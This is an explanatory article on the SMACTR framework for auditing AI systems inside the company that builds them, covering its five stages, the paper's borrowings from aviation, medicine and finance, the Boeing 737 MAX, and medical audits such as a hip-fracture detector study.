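# The SMACTR framework for internal algorithmic auditing

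## The problem the paper addresses and its argument from other industries

SMACTR is a procedure for auditing an artificial intelligence (AI) system inside the organisation that builds it, before release. The letters stand for the audit's five stages: Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. An artifact is a document that the audit produces or collects. Raji, Smart and colleagues presented the procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) at FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency held in Barcelona that January. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. Inioluwa Deborah Raji did the work as a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners included Google, and had moved to the AI Now Institute by the time of the conference, according to VentureBeat.

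### The accountability gap

"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" defines accountability as being answerable for a system, its behaviour and its possible effects. It argues that AI developers have no established process that makes them answerable before a system is released, and calls this lack the accountability gap. Developers struggle to foresee the harm their systems will do, and once a system is in use, they may be unable to trace a problem to the decision that caused it.

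The accountability that existed in 2020 came mostly from external audits, which are checks by people outside the organisation that builds the system. The best-known example is a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who also co-wrote the SMACTR paper. They tested commercial face-analysis systems and found large differences in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Raji and colleagues credit such work with making the public aware of the problem, but they see two limits to it. External audits tend to come after release, when the system has already affected people. Outsiders also usually see only a model's outputs for the inputs they give it. Companies often protect the training data and intermediate versions of a model as trade secrets, so an outsider can show that a system fails but not why.

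When the paper appeared, companies were publishing AI principles, which are statements of ethical aims such as keeping AI under human control or avoiding unfair bias. The paper cites a count of at least 63 public and private initiatives that had issued such statements. But companies lacked a proven method for checking a product against them. Ordinary quality assurance isn't enough because it checks whether a system works, and a system can work and still violate the principles. The paper compares this to a power plant that produces electricity reliably but pollutes the river.

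SMACTR is a framework for internal audits, in which employees check a system and its development against their organisation's AI principles. They can see the data, the code and the people involved early enough to recommend stopping the project. However, they are less independent than outside auditors because they share an employer with the team they audit. A company that writes its own principles can also make them lenient or vague. "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" acknowledges that critics call AI principles vague, but adopts them for lack of a more formal standard.

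### What the paper borrows

"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" mainly argues that other industries, such as aircraft manufacturing and banking, already audit themselves in ways that catch problems early. The paper takes specific practices from three of these industries.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* borrows checklists, traceability and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) from aerospace. Checklists prompt designers to consider questions they might otherwise skip. The paper warns that yes/no questions encourage box-ticking, and suggests asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk. Traceability means being able to follow each requirement from its source to the part of the design that meets it. This is harder in AI, where a large dataset may have no clear origin and nobody can say what a given model weight is for.

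Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a safety engineering method that lists the ways a design could fail and ranks them by risk. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, describes FMEA in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) as working from the bottom up. Engineers take each foreseeable failure of a component and work out its effect on the system and then on the airplane. The FAA considers an exhaustive part-by-part analysis impractical for modern microelectronics, so engineers may analyse functions instead and make up for the lost precision with more conservative assumptions. An FMEA of a neural network would presumably also have to analyse functions, since a network has no comparable list of parts. FMEA has a long record in safety engineering, but when Raji and colleagues adopted it for AI auditing in 2020, they knew of no case in which anyone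 had used it on the ethical risks of a large AI product.

Medical devices supply the idea that the maker must be able to prove how it developed the product. US law requires device makers to follow design controls, documented procedures which ensure that the finished device matches its intended use and that the maker has anticipated the risks. The intended use matters a great deal. A tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant in the highest, and the same image-recognition algorithm could carry very different risks depending on whether it looks for cats or for tumours. The evidence goes into a design history file, the full record of decisions and checks made during development. (The term is on its way out in American regulation: some passages that pointed to the design history file now point to design and development files, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Issues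 Technical Amendments to Align Device Regulations With the New QMSR*.)

AI already had two kinds of document that could contribute to such a file. A model card briefly states what a model is for, how its makers evaluated it and how it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet states how a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it should be used for. Five of the nine SMACTR authors had helped to write the paper that introduced model cards. The SMACTR authors also thought AI auditors should copy medicine's habit of recording the social conditions that affect whether a treatment works.

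The paper uses finance as an example of auditor access. Internal financial auditors typically have unrestricted access to the information, people and records they need, including for work the firm has outsourced. But auditing lagged behind technology for decades and caught up under pressure from scandals and legislation. When companies began to computerise their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept checking by hand, "around the computer". The Equity Funding Corporation scandal and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, both in the 1970s, pushed firms towards building controls into the accounting systems themselves, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led to further changes.

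These precedents make it plausible that internal audits help, but they don't provide an estimate of how much, least of all for AI. Raji and colleagues cite a rate of one commercial airline accident per two million flights, but they attribute it to manufacturers, airlines, governments and regulators working together over many years, so the figure doesn't isolate what checklists or FMEAs contributed.

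### Small risks that add up

The paper also argues mathematically for constant vigilance. In a complex system, the authors write, risk depends on the sum of the tiny probabilities of individual events, and if that sum grows without bound then "the probability of catastrophe goes to one". They cite the Borel-Cantelli lemmas, two results in probability theory, and conclude that we should never be satisfied with any safety standard.

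Suppose, as a simplification, that each use of a system has the same probability p of ending in catastrophe, regardless of how the other uses turn out. The chance that n uses all go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a billion, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10% after 100 million uses, 63% after a billion, and 95% after three billion.

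The paper gives one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour of use as the maximum failure probability for critical aerospace systems. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that aviation derived this figure from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and dividing the target among them gives each one 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figure therefore already accounts for some accumulation of risk across failure conditions. The FAA adds that its probability values are not goals for the accident rate, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

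Under the first lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events add up to a finite total, the chance that infinitely many of the events occur is zero, whether or not they are independent. Under the second, if the total is infinite and the events are independent, infinitely many of them occur with probability one. The paper's claim about catastrophe needs the second lemma, but the paper omits the independence condition.

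The independence condition matters. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of containing a flaw that causes a catastrophe at every use, then each use carries a risk of one in a thousand, and the sum of those risks over endless uses is infinite. Yet the chance of ever seeing a catastrophe stays at one in a thousand, because every use has the same outcome as the first. Real AI systems probably fall somewhere between this case and the independent one, because copies of a model share its flaws but are used by different people in different situations.

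Risk can also fall over time, if engineers keep finding and fixing faults. If the first use carries a risk of 1% and the nth use a risk of 1%/n², the risks add up to about 1.6% over an unlimited number of uses, so the chance of there ever being a catastrophe is at most about 1.6%. If the risk falls only as 1%/n, the sum grows without limit, and disaster is certain eventually if the uses are independent, though after a billion uses the chance is still only about 19%. A risk that never reaches zero therefore doesn't make disaster inevitable, provided it falls fast enough. This fits the paper's practical advice to keep working on safety better than its claim that we can never be satisfied with safety standards.

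A system can be less safe than its designers calculate if they wrongly assume that its parts fail independently. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. If one fault can disable both, the chance may be as high as one in 100,000. The FAA warns manufacturers that the independence they assume may not exist in practice and calls for specific studies to check it.

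### The regulator behind the audit, and the Boeing 737 MAX

Raji and colleagues concede that in the industries they borrow from, internal audits are one part of a wider system of checks backed by regulators. They also mention the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people, and conclude that work on safety is never finished and that business interests can compromise standards. Official inquiries published after the paper make the 737 MAX a bigger problem for the analogy than those lessons suggest.

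In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to false data from a single sensor. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted as the FAA's representatives, while the FAA office that oversaw them had a staff of 42 or 45, depending on the source. Boeing paid and supervised these representatives. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences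 of reporting it.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot failed to respond in time when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. The committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing shared this with the FAA. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a software fix there could be more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, even assuming that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months later.

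The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General supported the Democratic staff's criticism, which might otherwise seem harsh. The office concluded that the arrangement did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were adequately independent, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That is probably the most worrying finding for SMACTR, which consists of a process and its paperwork, because these failures occurred even though both organisations followed the process.

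The two 737 MAX crashes don't show that checks by insiders are useless. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reported that a panel of outside experts judged the process effective and warned against any move to "systematically dismantle" it or its use of delegation. US airlines had a single passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work. Congress kept delegation when it reformed the system through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation dates to 27 December 2020.

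Still, Boeing's representatives had a duty to a regulator, and the regulator could refuse a certificate. SMACTR provides for neither. Its auditors answer to the company, which decides whether to release the system. Aviation's safety record is therefore evidence for internal checks backed by an outside authority, and the 737 MAX case suggests that these checks weaken when that authority stops supervising closely. Oversight of medical devices has recently become closer. Since 2 February 2026, the Food and Drug Administration's *Quality Management System Regulation* has allowed the agency's inspectors to read manufacturers' internal audit reports, which earlier rules exempted from review.

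### Documented industries and fast ones

The analogy is also weak because AI development moves faster. Aerospace and medical-device firms combine newer methods with the "waterfall" approach, in which engineers write down the requirements, design to meet them and then verify the result. This leaves a record that an auditor can follow. AI teams mostly work in short, repeated cycles, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their work harder to audit. A team may never have written down its requirements, leaving the auditor with nothing to trace a bad output back to. AI models also blend their data sources, so a change in one place can alter behaviour elsewhere, and a test result for one version may not hold for the next.

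Even industries that document their work sometimes fail to update a risk analysis after a design change. Boeing completed its analysis of single and multiple failures in MCAS before it changed the software during flight testing, and it did not redo the analysis afterwards. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the company's own review found no process violation in this. That change affected one function of one aircraft, whereas an AI team that retrains its model every few weeks has to decide each time whether its old risk analysis still applies.

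*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* offers partial remedies. Teams can explicitly document the purpose, data and model so that hazards show up earlier, and auditors can help reconstruct missing records. The internal audit profession was also already studying how to audit in short cycles. The paper also calls for slower development and approvingly describes a proper audit as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

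## The five audit stages and the release decision, shown on two invented cases

Raji and colleagues explain SMACTR through Company X, an imaginary consultancy that builds custom AI systems for clients. Company X has five AI principles, which Raji and colleagues paraphrased from a survey of published ones: transparency; justice, fairness and non-discrimination; safety and non-maleficence (not doing harm); responsibility and accountability; and privacy. The company tries the audit on two projects. Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., a photo company, wants a smile detector to trigger its photo booth cameras. Another client wants a screening tool for child abuse, similar to those that help real child-welfare agencies decide which reports to investigate.

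*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* calls its procedure "validated" but reports no real audits. Both cases and their outcomes are invented, so they show how an audit would run but not whether it would catch anything. The filled-in templates published for the photo booth leave out the experimental results, interview transcripts, design history file and summary report, the documents most likely to show whether the audit had found anything.

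| Stage | Main artifacts | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements document, statement of AI principles | Product and engineering teams |
| Scoping | Social impact assessment, ethical review of the use case | Auditors |
| Mapping | Stakeholder map, interview records, first version of the FMEA | Auditors lead |
| Artifact Collection | Model cards, datasheets | Product and engineering teams |
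| Artifact Collection | Audit checklist | Auditors |
| Testing | Results of adversarial tests, ethical risk analysis chart | Auditors |
| Reflection | Final risk analysis, summary report | Auditors |
| Reflection | Remediation plan | Both |
| Reflection | Design history file | Combines documents from both |

### Scoping

The auditors first establish what the system is for, whom it might affect and which principles apply. They read the product team's requirements and look for similar systems elsewhere in the company, at competitors and in neighbouring industries, since their problems may recur in the new system. They hardly examine the new system itself at this stage.

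They then write a social impact assessment, which covers how the system could change people's lives (for example, their health, communities, property and rights) and how severe the harms would be in that setting. An internal board uses this assessment in an ethical review, where it considers whether the project fits the company's principles. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and marginalised groups to take part, because developers often can't see their own assumptions. They also suggest asking reviewers, after they give a first opinion, whether they might have reason to regret it later.

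The auditors foresee little worse from the photo booth than inconvenience, dissatisfied customers and some people being unable to use it. A bad screening tool, however, could lead to a child's death or the break-up of a family.

### Mapping

Next, the auditors find out who is building the system and how its parts fit together. They record each person's role so that someone can trace decisions later, read whatever design history exists and interview the developers. They also start the FMEA and rank the possible failures to decide what to test in a later stage.

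The auditors hold interviews partly because decisions that each look sensible can combine badly, and partly because a performance metric can hide a value judgement. The screening tool's error rates involve such a judgement. If the tool wrongly flags a family, it adds to staff workload and may separate a family that could have recovered. If it misses a case, a child whom the agency could have rescued may be injured or killed. Both failures threaten the safety principle, but for a given model, flagging more cases means fewer missed cases and more wrong flags. The team therefore has to decide how many unnecessary investigations it would accept to find one more child in danger. More data won't settle that, and Raji and colleagues think the auditors should get the team to state the values behind its choice.

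Mapping also reveals that the photo booth's design excludes some people, even if the smile detector is perfectly accurate. A camera that waits for a smile doesn't work well for some autistic people, whose expressions may differ from those the model expects, or for people from cultures with other norms about smiling. It also fails customers who want a serious picture.

### Collecting the documents

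In the third stage, the auditors use a checklist to see whether the team has produced the documents it should have, such as model cards, datasheets, design documents and system diagrams. If a document is missing, the auditors can either require the team to write it or write it themselves. Writing it themselves is a bit awkward, because they then assess the project from their own account of it.

All of this depends on the developer's cooperation. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), an outside audit of the social network formerly called Twitter, had only part of the platform's code and no access to its engineers. Its counterpart to SMACTR's mapping and artifact collection was a list of the points where the available code could be traced no further.

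For the photo booth, Raji and colleagues reuse a real model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues wrote it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) for a smile detector they had trained on CelebA, a public dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. According to the card, the model is unsuitable for judging emotion because annotators labelled the photographs by physical appearance, not by what anyone felt. The card gives error rates by age and gender but not by skin type, although it lists skin type as a factor that could matter. The model's "smiling" classifications were wrong most often for older men, and it missed more smiles among men than among women.

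Mitchell and colleagues concluded that it might not be advisable to use the model on a diverse audience. A public photo booth has such an audience, so Company X would have had a reason for caution before running any tests of its own. This is probably the best evidence in either case that the paperwork is useful, because the model and its errors are real.

In their datasheet, Raji and colleagues describe the people in CelebA as 14.2% lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned, citing *Diversity in Faces* by Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019). The figures in that source are 14.2% darker and 85.8% lighter. The age and gender figures match the source, so Raji and colleagues evidently swapped the two skin-tone labels. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, confirm the direction of the skew. They measured skin tone automatically in 30,000 images derived from CelebA and classed 74.4%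 as light and 25.6% as dark. The exact percentages depend on the method, and Merler and colleagues caution that "darker" and "lighter" don't mean the same thing in every dataset they compare.

The swap matters because Raji and colleagues later propose, as one remedy, adding more people from groups that are scarce in CelebA. An engineer who trusted the datasheet would collect more light-skinned faces and make the imbalance worse. The example still works with the correct figures, but the fairness concern becomes a more familiar one, that the detector was trained on few dark-skinned faces and may work poorly for dark-skinned people. Nine authors missed the mistake while demonstrating careful documentation, and SMACTR has no step in which someone else checks the auditors' documents.

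### Testing

The auditors now try to make the system fail, starting with the failures the FMEA ranked highest. In this adversarial testing, they mostly choose inputs that might expose a problem, such as faces from groups the model may handle badly, though adversarial testing can also mean imitating an attacker. Auditors should consider combinations of traits as well as single ones, since a model may work for women and for dark-skinned people in general but not for dark-skinned women. Afterwards they update the FMEA with what they found. The company can repeat such tests after release.

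For the smile detector, Raji and colleagues propose counterfactual examples. The auditors would change one feature of a face, keep the rest the same and check whether the model's answer changes. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) had applied this idea to smile detection, also with CelebA. The test could only vary features that the dataset's annotators had labelled, and only in the way they had labelled them. For instance, it would inherit the assumption in CelebA's labels that gender is binary and visible in a photograph.

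Thong and colleagues later ran a test of this kind on commercial smile detectors, using an image generator to alter the skin colour of faces. When they made the skin darker, Amazon's detector went from missing 7.2% of smiles to missing 11.2%, and Microsoft's went from 2.7% to 4.4%. So the unfairness that the invented case predicts does occur in real products, although the effect is modest. Redder skin had a larger effect in the other direction: Microsoft's accuracy on people who weren't smiling fell from 80.8% to 69.8%. An auditor who compared only light and dark skin would have missed this. (The generator sometimes altered the background or the direction of a person's gaze as well, so skin colour may not account for the whole difference.)

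For the screening tool, the auditors would enter a varied set of profiles, then change details that correlate with race or poverty and see whether the predictions changed. Raji and colleagues give no results for either system. They simply write that the smile detector works worse for some underrepresented groups, which puts the fairness principle at risk. Privacy is at risk in both projects because the screening tool uses children's records and the smile detector uses images of faces, which are biometric data.

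The auditors enter these risks in the ethical risk analysis chart. They use the adversarial tests to estimate how likely each failure is, and the social impact assessment and the interviews to estimate how severe it would be. They combine the two estimates to rate the risk high, mid or low. A failure that is both likely and dangerous gets the highest priority.

Failures that are likely but not severe, or severe but unlikely, are harder to rate, and Raji and colleagues give no rule for them. The two cases include one of each. A photo booth might miss smiles many times a day with little harm, while a screening tool might, on rare occasions, miss a child in mortal danger. If the auditors simply average likelihood and severity, both failures could be rated "mid", which seems clearly wrong for the second.

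Adversarial tests are also a poor guide to likelihood, because auditors pick the inputs to cause failures. Suppose they try 100 unusual faces and the detector fails on 30. If 1% of customers have faces like these and the detector works for everyone else, it will fail for about 0.3% of customers, not 30%. But the failure rate within that 1% is still about 30%, and these are presumably the customers a fairness principle should protect. The chart has one likelihood per risk, so the auditors would need to state which rate they used.

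### Reflection and the two outcomes

In the last stage, the auditors compare the test results with the company's principles and finalise the risk analysis. They should consider how people will actually use the system, which may differ from what its designers intended, and whether real data will drift from the training data. They work with the engineers to write a remediation plan for reducing the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The design history file contains the documents from all five stages, and the summary report condenses it.

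Company X "could be confident to greenlight" the smile detector once it had met certain conditions. The company could train a new version on more varied data, and treat a smile as a good pose for a photograph rather than a sign of happiness. The automatic trigger would be off by default, and customers would have to give permission on the screen before it started. The booth might also carry a notice about how the company stores face data.

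These measures are sensible, but they address different problems. More varied data might help the model recognise more kinds of smile, but it doesn't help a customer who wants a serious picture. The opt-in helps that customer, provided the booth has another way to take the photograph. The conditions don't include testing the retrained model, which could have new faults.

The screening tool fares worse. Raji and colleagues think the project might stall or even be cancelled, and that Company X would need to look further into the ethics of using the tool this way and whether its team could carry out the remediation plan.

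Stopping has risks too, because people would then screen reports without the tool, and they also make mistakes. The invented case doesn't compare screening with and without the tool. The evidence from real tools is mixed. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced one for screening calls about possible abuse, after two researchers had carried out an ethical analysis. The county later had the tool's impact independently evaluated, according to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research which found that the decisions the Allegheny tool predicted were racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding the tool. Other research cited there found that the call screeners knew little about how the tool worked and thought it unreliable.

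On the other hand, *Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment in which giving child-protection workers an algorithm's predictions seems to have reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The estimates are imprecise, and children were classed as low-risk by the algorithm's own score, but a comparison based on harm to the children gave a result in the same direction.

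These findings are compatible, since a tool can be more biased than the workers who correct it and still help them do better. Feeding profiles to the model wouldn't show Company X's auditors whether it helps, because that depends on what workers do with its output. They would probably need a supervised trial, which would mean letting the project continue for a while in a limited form.

### The go/no-go decision

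The decision to release or stop a system appears only in the paper's overview figure, which Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) reproduced in *The medical algorithmic audit* when they adapted SMACTR for health care. The figure's sixth column, "post audit", covers go/no-go decisions, design mitigations and tracking whether the team implements them. Raji and colleagues don't explain this column in the text. They write that the auditors present their findings to the company's leadership and the product team, and that the auditors and leadership can review the remediation plan to inform decisions about release. Presumably the leadership decides and the auditors advise, but Raji and colleagues don't specify this, whether auditors can veto a release, or whether leaders who overrule them have to give reasons.

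SMACTR also has no pass mark. "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" raises the question of how close to equal a classifier's performance must be across groups. It notes that safety engineers usually set a level below which they will tolerate a risk, and suggests that people working on AI ethics could develop something similar. A risk ranking doesn't supply such a level, and Liu and colleagues warn against using risk scores as thresholds. The nearest thing to a criterion is that the design history file should point to evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks, but the paper doesn't explain how to compare the two.

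Amazon's smile detector caught 88.8% of smiles on the darkened faces, compared with 92.8% on the faces with unaltered skin tones. A product manager could say that it works 96% as well on darker skin, and an auditor could say that it misses 56% more smiles. Both would be right, so a company that chose its measure after seeing the results could choose the one that allowed a release. The company could prevent this by setting the measure and the limit during scoping, which SMACTR permits but does not require.

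Other audits do end in a verdict. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that an auditor check a system against a particular standard, such as a regulation, publish a report and certify whether the system passed or failed. This works only if the standard is specific enough for the auditor to tell whether a system meets it. "Justice, fairness and non-discrimination" is too vague for that, so a company using SMACTR would first have to turn its principles into requirements that an auditor can check.

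Raji and colleagues leave open which systems a company should audit. They wrote SMACTR for organisations that have already decided to hold an audit, and they allow a lighter version where a full one seems excessive. A company that audited only obviously dangerous products, like the screening tool, would probably have skipped the photo booth, which looked harmless until the auditors began listing the people it wouldn't work for.

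## Medical audits that used the framework, and its wider uptake

Health researchers have used an adapted version of SMACTR to audit real AI systems rather than invented cases. Liu and colleagues, a team of clinicians and computer scientists, published the adaptation, called the medical algorithmic audit, in April 2022 after getting feedback from Raji. Their worked example, an audit of a hip fracture detector, came out the same day.

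### What changed for health care

SMACTR checks a system against its maker's own AI principles, but Liu and colleagues check it against patient safety, quality of care and the fair distribution of care, which they regard as common aims of medical AI. In scoping, the auditors write down what the system is for and what should improve if it works. The hip fracture detector was meant to find fractures at the top of the thigh bone on X-rays, so that patients would reach surgery sooner and have fewer unnecessary scans. A hospital can measure how long patients wait for surgery, which makes waiting time a firmer standard than a principle such as "responsibility". The auditors also name any outcomes so severe that they should never happen, much as hospitals do with operations on the wrong limb.

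Both hospitals and developers can run the audit. A hospital that audits a tool it has bought is doing an external audit in Raji and colleagues' sense, since it didn't build the system. It can have a doctor check the output, use a different care pathway for some patients or stop using the tool, but it can't retrain the model. The developer can do that, and can also change the score at which the model raises an alarm or narrow its intended use. Liu and colleagues would like hospitals and developers to audit together, but leave open who should lead, because few people have both the clinical and the computing skills.

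Liu and colleagues also disagree somewhat with Raji and colleagues about access. Raji and colleagues favor insiders mainly because insiders can see the data and the code. Liu and colleagues think auditors get most of the benefit of access by feeding the model new cases and looking at its answers. They give the full training data a low priority because a model can make almost no errors on it and still do badly in a hospital. If they're right, outsiders are at less of a disadvantage in finding failures than Raji and colleagues suggest, though outsiders would still need the developer's records to trace a failure to the decision that caused it.

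The testing stage gains exploratory error analysis, in which auditors look for patterns in the model's mistakes, and subgroup testing, in which they measure performance separately for different kinds of patient or image. Liu and colleagues also count a correct answer as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed process, since the model will probably go wrong later.

One of their examples is a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its performance is reported as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for images with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model had partly learned to recognise patients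 whom doctors had already diagnosed, and it was worse at finding untreated patients, who most needed to be found.

Finally, Liu and colleagues expect the audit to be repeated. SMACTR's overview figure leads to a go/no-go decision, whereas theirs ends with planning a re-audit. Clinical practice changes and developers update their models, so even an accurate audit can go out of date.

### The risk priority number

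The medical audit keeps SMACTR's failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and ranks possible failures by a risk priority number, which combines up to three scores: how severe the effects would be, how often the failure is likely to occur, and how well existing checks would detect it before it did harm.

The hip fracture auditors scored the severity and occurrence of failures from 1 to 4. For severity, 1 meant a minor failure that injured nobody and needed no intervention, and 4 meant a catastrophic one that could injure or kill a patient and badly damage trust. For occurrence, 1 meant at most once in six months and 4 meant several times a day. The auditors left out detection because most failures would have been hard to catch in the hospital's normal workflow, so nearly all would have had the same score.

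The number is meant to show which risks need attention first and to give the next audit a baseline. Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't measure safety, and that auditors shouldn't invent a cut-off below which a risk is acceptable.

Arithmetic supports the warning. If the auditors multiply the two scores, as is common in FMEA, a failure that could kill someone but happens at most twice a year scores 4 × 1 = 4. A harmless failure that happens several times a day scores 1 × 4 = 4. With any pass mark, the auditors would have to accept both failures or reject both.

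The occurrence score also depends on how busy the hospital is. If a failure affects one X-ray in a thousand, a department that takes 20 a day will see it about once every 50 days, and a network that takes 3,000 a day will see it about three times a day. The network's occurrence score would be higher even though each patient faces the same risk. The score makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it would be a strange way to judge whether the model is good enough.

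Liu and colleagues suggest a different kind of limit, the "hard stop" threshold. The hospital and the other parties agree in advance on a minimum level of measured performance, and the hospital withdraws the system immediately if it falls below that level. SMACTR has no equivalent, though a hard stop applies to systems already in use and so doesn't determine whether to release one.

### The hip fracture audit

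*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) tested a neural network trained on 45,786 hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. Five of the seven authors had written the 2017 paper that introduced the network, so this was close to an internal audit. But they were mostly academics and probably had less to lose from bad results than a company with a product to launch.

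They first compared the model with five radiologists on 400 X-rays, half of which showed a fracture. The model's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. The model missed nine fractures (95.5% sensitivity) and raised one false alarm (99.5% specificity).

The comparison is a little generous to the model, whose lead came partly from the radiologists' caution. Radiologists could answer that a fracture was likely but needed further imaging, and the main analysis counted this as not finding one. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues counted those answers as fractures, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with a margin of error that included the model's score. They reasonably preferred the main analysis because they wanted to know whether the model could spare patients a second scan.

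A model this good on average seems a fair test of whether an audit adds anything. The planned subgroup tests found little. Performance was similar for men and women and dipped slightly for patients over 80, as the radiologists' did. The radiologists beat the model only on subtle fractures, of which there were just nine.

In the error analysis, a radiologist looked through the model's ten mistakes and noticed that abnormal bones and joints came up unusually often. The team went back to the 400 images and found six such cases, some with Paget's disease, which disrupts the structure of bone, and others with a severely deformed hip joint. The model had got three of the six wrong, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall. It had missed two fractures and raised its only false alarm.

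With three errors in only six cases, the true error rate for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The auditors also found the group by looking at the errors, which tends to exaggerate a pattern. Still, if the ten mistakes had fallen at random among the 400 images, the chance of three or more being in a particular group of six would be about one in 4,600. Even allowing for the many other groups a radiologist might have noticed, the problem is probably real. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say that the audit was meant to discover possible failures, not to prove them statistically. The proposed remedy was to keep monitoring these cases and, if the failure was confirmed, to exclude patients with deformed hips from the intended use.

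The model also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would easily see. Heat maps of the image areas that influenced the model suggested that it relied mainly on the inner edge of the bone and made little use of the outer edge. The broken pieces may have happened to line up along the inner edge, making the bone look intact there. The team was cautious about this explanation because it rested on one image and heat maps are known to mislead.

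It is unclear how much credit SMACTR deserves for these findings, because they came from exploratory error analysis, which Liu and colleagues had added. A radiologist could have reviewed ten mistakes without doing the rest of the audit, although the earlier stages help in judging what a failure would mean for patients. The methods that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list don't include adversarial testing, the core of SMACTR's own testing stage.

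The auditors also couldn't compare performance across racial and ethnic groups, because they couldn't get race and ethnicity data for the Adelaide patients. That comparison is central to SMACTR, and even an auditor with full access to a system can't make it without that data.

### The same model at Stanford

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the most serious problem outside the audit, in a conventional external validation. They ran the unchanged model on 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them with fractures. The AUC was still 0.980, but the model missed ten of the 40 fractures, and sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. The team said this would make the model clinically unusable there.

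A model can keep a high AUC and still miss many fractures because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks the images. Turning its scores into yes or no answers also requires a threshold, which the team had set at 0.62 using the Adelaide images. At Stanford, many fractures scored below 0.62 but still above most of the healthy hips. When the team lowered the threshold to 0.0001, sensitivity rose to about 97%, but the model also wrongly flagged about 12% of healthy hips. They chose that threshold after seeing the Stanford results, so it would need checking on new images.

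This is a problem for an internal audit done before release. The Adelaide team could have examined its own data carefully without learning that the threshold would fail in California. It found out because colleagues at Stanford supplied images. A developer with many customers would need to get data from each of them, or let them test the model themselves, as Liu and colleagues recommend.

The model hadn't yet been used in patient care, and the team planned a randomised trial next. The audit shows that the method can find faults in a strong model before release, but not whether patients are better off when a hospital audits its AI.

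### Audits of tools already in use

A study in Birmingham, England, could have provided some evidence on that. In 2022, Kale, Liu and Denniston, two of whom had helped write the medical algorithmic audit, published a protocol for auditing DERM, an AI system that helps triage patients with suspected skin cancer. Skin Analytics makes DERM, and University Hospitals Birmingham was already using it. The researchers planned to take DERM through all five stages of the audit with its developers. They also planned to interview the people involved about whether the audit helped them detect and report safety problems, and how it fitted with the hospital's existing checks.

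Those interviews would have been valuable, because the hip fracture audit shows little about how the method works in a busy hospital. But web and PubMed searches turn up only the protocol, not any results. The researchers described the study as the first of several. Sonam Vadera, a radiologist who works with the trust's AI team, describes a later project that set out to apply the medical algorithmic audit to a commercial system for reporting chest X-rays autonomously.

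Meanwhile, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reported on DERM's use in 14,500 cases at two National Health Service hospitals in the UK. Some of the researchers worked for Skin Analytics. Among the 8,571 lesions with a confirmed outcome, DERM detected at least 95% of melanomas. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) pointed out in a commentary that Skin Analytics had changed the algorithm partway through. In their *Response*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues accepted that missing outcomes might have caused some bias but denied that it substantially undermined the results. They added that the company's quarterly monitoring, by then covering about 30,000 lesions with a final diagnosis, still showed DERM meeting its targets.

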